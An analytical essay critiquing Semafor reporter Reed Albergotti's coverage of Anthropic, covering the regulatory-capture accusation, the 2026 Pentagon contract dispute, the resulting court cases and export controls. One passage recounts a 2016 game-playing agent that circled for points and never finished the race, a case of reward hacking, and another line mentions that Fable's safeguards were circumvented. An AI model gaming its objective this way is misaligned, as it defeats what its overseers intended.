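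David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's "AI czar", responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means shaping regulation to serve one company and burden its competitors. Sacks added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

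On 17 October Albergotti addressed the question of motive, writing that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the dispute was a real philosophical divide about the nature of AI. He cited no inside sources and no new comment from Anthropic. He based this judgment on his "many years of experience in weighing corporate BS", which readers cannot check.

The speech itself contained better evidence. Clark recalled that in December 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about an AI agent playing a boat racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent had learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same high-score barrels and setting itself on fire. The two men saw this as a small example of a system pursuing the wrong goal. They were worrying in public about AI safety years before they had a company that could profit from it. Albergotti's own reporting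 that Anthropic had angered the White House and refused government work is also evidence. It is ambiguous, though, because in May he had suggested that defying Trump might help Anthropic recruit researchers and put it in a better position under the next president.

### Why sincerity isn't enough

Albergotti reduced Sacks's charge to the claim that talk of AI safety was "a mere commercial tactic". Sincerity would answer that claim, but not the charge of regulatory capture, which depends on what a company does to the rules and who pays to comply with them. An executive can honestly believe that AI is dangerous and also back laws that his own company can afford to comply with more easily than its rivals can.

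California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is the best test of the charge. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei pointed out that it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Because small startups are exempt, Sacks's complaint about startups fits this law badly. Anthropic could still gain in other ways, since a company that already publishes its safety plans has less to change than a large rival that doesn't.

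Amodei also argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. That argument applies to startups that build products on Claude, but not to those training competing models.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is much harder to defend. In his May article, Albergotti reported that 600 AI bills appeared in the US in 2024 and 100 became law. One company can hardly have been behind most of them. Albergotti didn't use these figures in October, though they would have been a stronger reply to Sacks than a judgment about sincerity.

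Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made the accusation more carefully. He said safety groups were using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The worry is reasonable, since a rule for the companies based in California can in practice become a national one. Amodei answered that he preferred a single federal standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. This is consistent with opposing the moratorium, which offered no federal rules in place of the state ones.

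In his speech, Clark also asked the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. These fairly modest demands would burden Anthropic, and it's not clear how they would keep out a competitor. Sacks could still have used Clark's remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader will see as a plan to exploit fear.

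Several of the people judging Anthropic had interests of their own. Axios asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, given his background among wealthy Silicon Valley investors. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks denied targeting the company. He noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and said Anthropic had deliberately cast itself as Trump's foe.

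### The objections Albergotti printed

Albergotti's Room for Disagreement section drew on a debate between two people worried about AI. Liron Shapira, a safety commentator, accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincerely concerned, and thought this made the company hypocritical. He accused it of "tractability washing", apparently meaning that its work makes a dangerous problem look manageable, and said that by building AI it "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on AI safety, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but should approach government differently. He also thought it would be better if nobody were moving toward superintelligence.

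Shapira's objection is serious, and Albergotti deserves credit for printing it. If Anthropic's founders believe what they say, they have more to explain than they would if they were cynics. The journalist Derek Thompson later put a similar question to Clark, asking why private companies should build something that Anthropic compares to nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that produces cars and nuclear weapons at the same time, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. His answer is an argument for regulation, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should run one of the factories.

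But neither critic disputed Albergotti's view of Anthropic's sincerity. Nobody in the section argued Sacks's position that regulation could favor Anthropic whatever its founders believe.

### Moravec's paradox and human supervision

Albergotti used Moravec's paradox to explain how informed people could disagree so sharply. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that reasoning tasks were easier for machines than the perception and movement that a small child manages. Albergotti applied the idea more loosely, to mean that AI may help to cure cancer but still makes basic mistakes on simple tasks. He concluded that it "will still require human supervision for most tasks for the foreseeable future".

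The paradox supports both sides of his argument. Sacks thought the mistakes showed that AI was improving gradually and wouldn't replace most workers. Albergotti thought Clark would find this premature, because AI might learn to improve itself. Albergotti reasoned that if more scale didn't fix the mistakes, researchers would try to make AI predictable and understandable, and that success would produce a much safer kind of system. He gave less attention to the possibility that scale would remove many of the mistakes but leave the models just as hard to understand.

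A little over a year later, the forecast about supervision holds for high-stakes work, at least in the companies' rules. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, credit and policing. Its 2025 policy had covered only "decisions", and OpenAI presumably broadened it because customers now let models act as well as advise. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review advice in areas such as law and medicine, and requires that someone be able to stop any dangerous equipment Claude controls.

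These rules are better evidence of who people want to hold responsible than of what AI can do. A bank's customers may want a person to answer for a refused loan even if the model rarely gets one wrong. The rules also leave out much ordinary work, including most programming, and Albergotti's forecast now looks wrong there. AI agents complete long programming jobs without anyone checking each step, although people often still set the task and look over the result. "Most tasks" is defensible only if that counts as supervision. Clark worried most about programming, because AI systems could use it to build their successors.

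## The Pentagon dispute and the export controls of 2026

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. Such a designation restricts defense contractors' use of the supplier's products. Hegseth also told contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

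These facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in August 2026. She drew on private emails and on declarations that officials made after Albergotti's main articles on the dispute, so her order is a useful check on those articles.

### The conversation with Palantir

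On 17 February Albergotti traced the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon to a routine check-in between Anthropic and Palantir. US forces had seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens. Soon afterwards an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive, who gathered that Anthropic disapproved of this use of Claude. The executive told the Pentagon, according to a senior Defense Department official. The official worked for one side of the dispute and apparently knew of the conversation only through Palantir. Anthropic's spokesman called the account "false" and said the company had held only "routine discussions on strictly technical matters" with its partners.

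Such a conversation probably took place. In a declaration in March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor had questioned the technology's use in an operation. In the order, Judge Lin didn't name the vendor and noted that the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Before the penalties, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the use, and the government didn't dispute this.

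The conversation can't have started the conflict, though, because the two sides had been arguing about the contract since the fall. Albergotti wrote on 17 February that the conflict began in early January, but a week later he reported an angry exchange from December.

In his opinion section, Albergotti wrote that Claude had played no meaningful role in the raid because the technology wasn't yet good enough "to warrant so much concern". This view dated quickly, as by early March the military was using Claude extensively in Palantir's Maven system in the war with Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

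He also cited Elon Musk, who reportedly cut off Starlink internet access during a Ukrainian military operation, as a warning about technologists who get too involved in how governments use their products. But Anthropic couldn't have done the same. Its limits on how the Pentagon used its models existed only in the contract, and according to evidence the government didn't rebut, the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

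Albergotti concluded that if Anthropic didn't want to supply the military, it shouldn't be surprised when the government looked elsewhere, but that the Pentagon's threats were "out of proportion". Amodei seems to have accepted the first point, since he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The missile question and the forecast

Albergotti's article of 24 February described the December exchange. Michael had asked Amodei whether, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, Anthropic would refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defense. Its spokesman called the administration's version "patently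 false" and said every draft of the contract would have allowed missile defense.

Michael later gave an account close to the administration's version under his own name. He declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The two versions may be compatible. Anthropic could have suggested phone calls as a general way to handle exceptions, then written missile defense into its drafts so that nobody would have to call. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," which is a strong objection to the phone calls but a weak one to a written exception.

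Albergotti then forecast that the Pentagon would most likely force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. His source, a senior Pentagon official, had said Hegseth would do both.

The two measures are hard to reconcile, because the act would treat Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treats it as a danger. Sarah Heck, by then Anthropic's head of policy, said Hegseth had presented them as alternatives, and the government didn't dispute her account of the meeting. Albergotti could have asked the official how both could be true. He was right that a lawsuit might follow, although Anthropic sued over the designation, not the act.

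### Was the surveillance already illegal?

After Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, Albergotti called Anthropic's predicament "a self-inflicted wound" in the "Reed's view" section of a Semafor article. He argued that domestic surveillance by the Pentagon is illegal, so an "all lawful uses" contract would already have ruled it out. He added that Anthropic wasn't against autonomous weapons in principle and only thought its models weren't ready, which made this "more of a user manual issue than a policy". He also wrote that the company could have built safeguards into the model, since the Pentagon didn't seem to mind that.

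The argument about surveillance is too simple because the law limits how the military can spy on Americans but leaves a gap for data that the government buys. Companies sell records of people's phone locations and online activity, and an AI model could combine huge numbers of them into profiles of individuals. Amodei had told Michael that AI allows surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

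This gap was apparently the main issue in the talks. In a memo to employees, which The Information obtained and The Decoder quotes, Amodei wrote that near the end the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said this was the one line that exactly matched the scenario Anthropic feared most. Amodei was giving one side's account and rallying his staff, but OpenAI's conduct supports what he wrote. On the day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI agreed to a Pentagon deal for "all lawful purposes". Three days later, after a backlash from employees and the public, it added a clause against tracking Americans through "commercially acquired" personal data. The clause would have been unnecessary if the law already dealt with the problem.

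Albergotti didn't revise his view. On 4 March he rightly attributed the claim of illegality to defense officials. In June he repeated in his own voice that the military has no legal authority for mass surveillance.

His point also works against the Pentagon. If the law already banned what Anthropic wanted to ban, accepting the company's wording would have placed few new limits on the military. The better argument for the Pentagon is that a contract term would let a supplier dispute the government's reading of the law, perhaps during an operation.

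The phrase "all lawful uses" offered Anthropic less protection on weapons than Albergotti implied. Amodei pointed out in his memo that the requirement for a person to be involved in firing weapons is Pentagon policy, which Hegseth could change alone. The comparison with a user manual fits part of Anthropic's case, because Amodei had told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail. But Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise to follow those limits, and a customer can ignore a manual.

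The suggestion about built-in safeguards is the weakest of the three. Amodei argued that a model can't tell whether a person is supervising it or whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans. He called such safeguards in military use "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". The Pentagon also objected to them. A week later, Albergotti himself quoted Michael as saying that Lockheed Martin shouldn't design weapons with a model that had Anthropic's "policy bias".

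### The case for Anthropic's stand

Employees at rival AI companies signed open letters backing Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. At the end of its article, Semafor quoted the writer Scott Alexander, who praised Amodei for "having a spine" and called him "a precious resource that must be defended".

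Some of this support was for the two limits themselves. Amodei said that what the government wanted would undermine "fundamental liberties" and, because the models weren't reliable enough, put soldiers and civilians at risk. But according to Albergotti, almost everyone he had talked to in Silicon Valley, whether or not they agreed with Anthropic, thought companies should be able to set the terms of their government contracts without fear of punishment. In a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, 38 employees of major AI companies added that the penalties would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could cause a catastrophe.

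This is a good answer to the phrase "self-inflicted wound". Anthropic could have avoided the penalties by signing, so in that sense it brought them on itself. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and it was Hegseth who chose to go after the company's other customers. Albergotti came close to saying this on 4 March, when he wrote that it was up to the administration to find a way to de-escalate.

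### The silent investors

The same article reported that Anthropic's investors had stayed quiet. Two people briefed on a meeting between Hegseth and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Jassy had declined to take Anthropic's side, although Amazon had invested billions in the company. This was a scoop, but the article also contains evidence against its headline's claim that the investors didn't have Anthropic's back. One investor feared that speaking up would inflame the administration. Another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, in which case keeping quiet was a way of helping.

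According to The Information, Reuters reported the day before Albergotti's article appeared that several investors had also privately contacted the Trump administration to try to calm the dispute. A trade group whose members include Amazon wrote to the Pentagon to express concern about the designation. The investors did have complaints, and one person briefed on the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had "an ego and diplomacy problem". This evidence suggests that they disliked Amodei's tactics and wanted a settlement, but were not abandoning the company.

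### The leaked memo

In *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, Albergotti (2026) blamed Amodei for making things worse. He wrote on 6 March that Anthropic had seemed to have the upper hand until The Information obtained the memo, which he described as "railing against rival OpenAI and calling Trump a petty dictator".

The text that The Decoder quotes is different. "We haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)," Amodei wrote, referring to Altman. The line directly criticizes Altman's flattery, but it also implies that Trump enjoys the kind of praise dictators receive, so it's easy to see why the White House was furious. Still, it doesn't call Trump a dictator, and the word "petty" doesn't appear in the quoted passages. Since Albergotti was criticizing a chief executive for careless words, he should have quoted them.

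He also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amodei's memo "egged them on to follow through with threats" to designate the company. The dates in Judge Lin's order don't fit this account well. Michael argued for the designation in a memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, a day before Amodei's memo became public. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that officials had known about Amodei's memo.

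The memo may still have ended the talks. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Information wrote that the memo "derailed" the negotiations, and later that week Michael announced that there were none, according to Fortune (2026). Most likely, Hegseth had already decided on the designation, and the memo ruined the best chance of reversing it. Albergotti was probably right that the memo did damage, and Amodei apologized for it, but the administration had gone beyond threats before the memo leaked.

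### Pressure through the press

Much of this coverage relied on unnamed officials, which raises the suspicion that they were using Semafor and Axios to put pressure on Anthropic. The timing fits, because the reports reached readers, including Anthropic's customers, while the two sides were still negotiating. In mid-February, senior officials told Axios that they might ban the company from military work, and within days a defense official told Albergotti about a possible supply chain risk designation. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, an official listed the punishments to Albergotti and added that rival companies were close to signing.

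In emails to Michael at the time, Amodei complained about public statements by "senior administration officials". Lin contrasted the respectful private talks with Hegseth's threats and public penalties, and concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The Pentagon made the same accusation against Anthropic in Michael's memorandum on the designation, which said the company was using the negotiations for its own public relations and becoming "increasingly hostile" through the press.

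None of this makes Albergotti's reporting improper. A threat from a senior official is news even if the official wants it published, and the threatened designation did follow. He printed Anthropic's denials, and in February he described the threats to contractors as "hazy". He could also have told readers what the officials stood to gain from talking to him, particularly since he based his forecast about the Defense Production Act on one of their threats.

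### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the company had to challenge them in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sabotage of national security systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Court | Federal district court | Appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
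| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon thought essential |

Judge Lin also ruled against Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The law she applied is about adversaries who might sabotage a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. She wrote that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic but couldn't impose sweeping penalties for criticism. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

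The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In September it found "ample support" for the Pentagon's judgment (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, which is another problem for Albergotti's advice to rely on such restrictions.

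CCIA, a technology trade association, criticized the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain. In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

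Albergotti had written in March that Anthropic had "a good shot" in court, and its one win and one loss roughly bear that out. The Room for Disagreement section of the 27 February article had said the dispute would probably blow over, but it hadn't.

### The export controls

In June the government put export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. In a Semafor column on 17 June, Albergotti argued that Anthropic wasn't fundamentally opposed to the administration's economic goals and had got into trouble through the way it talked. Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which some officials took as fear-mongering. Then, when it released Fable, Anthropic had praised its safety testing so highly that the government was surprised when someone got around the model's safeguards. Albergotti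 wrote that "smart companies" try to make their differences with the government look small.

OpenAI's experience partly supports this. Altman claimed the same red lines as Anthropic and got a contract. But OpenAI also accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms that Anthropic had refused, so the companies differed in substance as well as tone.

In the later court rulings, Lin agreed with Albergotti that Anthropic's public manner had provoked the government, and found the penalties unlawful for that reason. The Washington court upheld the designation partly because it thought the dispute was about the contract, not Anthropic's public advocacy. If Albergotti is right about the cause, Anthropic has the stronger legal case, and "self-inflicted" reads more as a criticism of the government than of the company.

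His explanation is harder to test for the export controls, which neither ruling was about. A more modest announcement might have made the jailbreak less embarrassing, but it wouldn't have made the model safer, and a government worried about foreigners misusing Fable would have had the same reason to act. Relations also weren't uniformly bad before June. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, which both sides had reason to want, since agencies could use the model to find weaknesses in their own software.

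Trump said at the G7 summit that talks about restoring the models were "going fine". Anthropic released their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*. The controls didn't stop the company from launching stronger models, though the launch alone doesn't show that the government had lifted the June restrictions.

Albergotti's column also predicted that within a year Anthropic might "have the last laugh" as a successful public company. It did so in about five months, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by late November it was also losing allies who had helped to create it. Another Semafor reporter, Gold (2026), covered a quarrel that fall over an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, she described a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.
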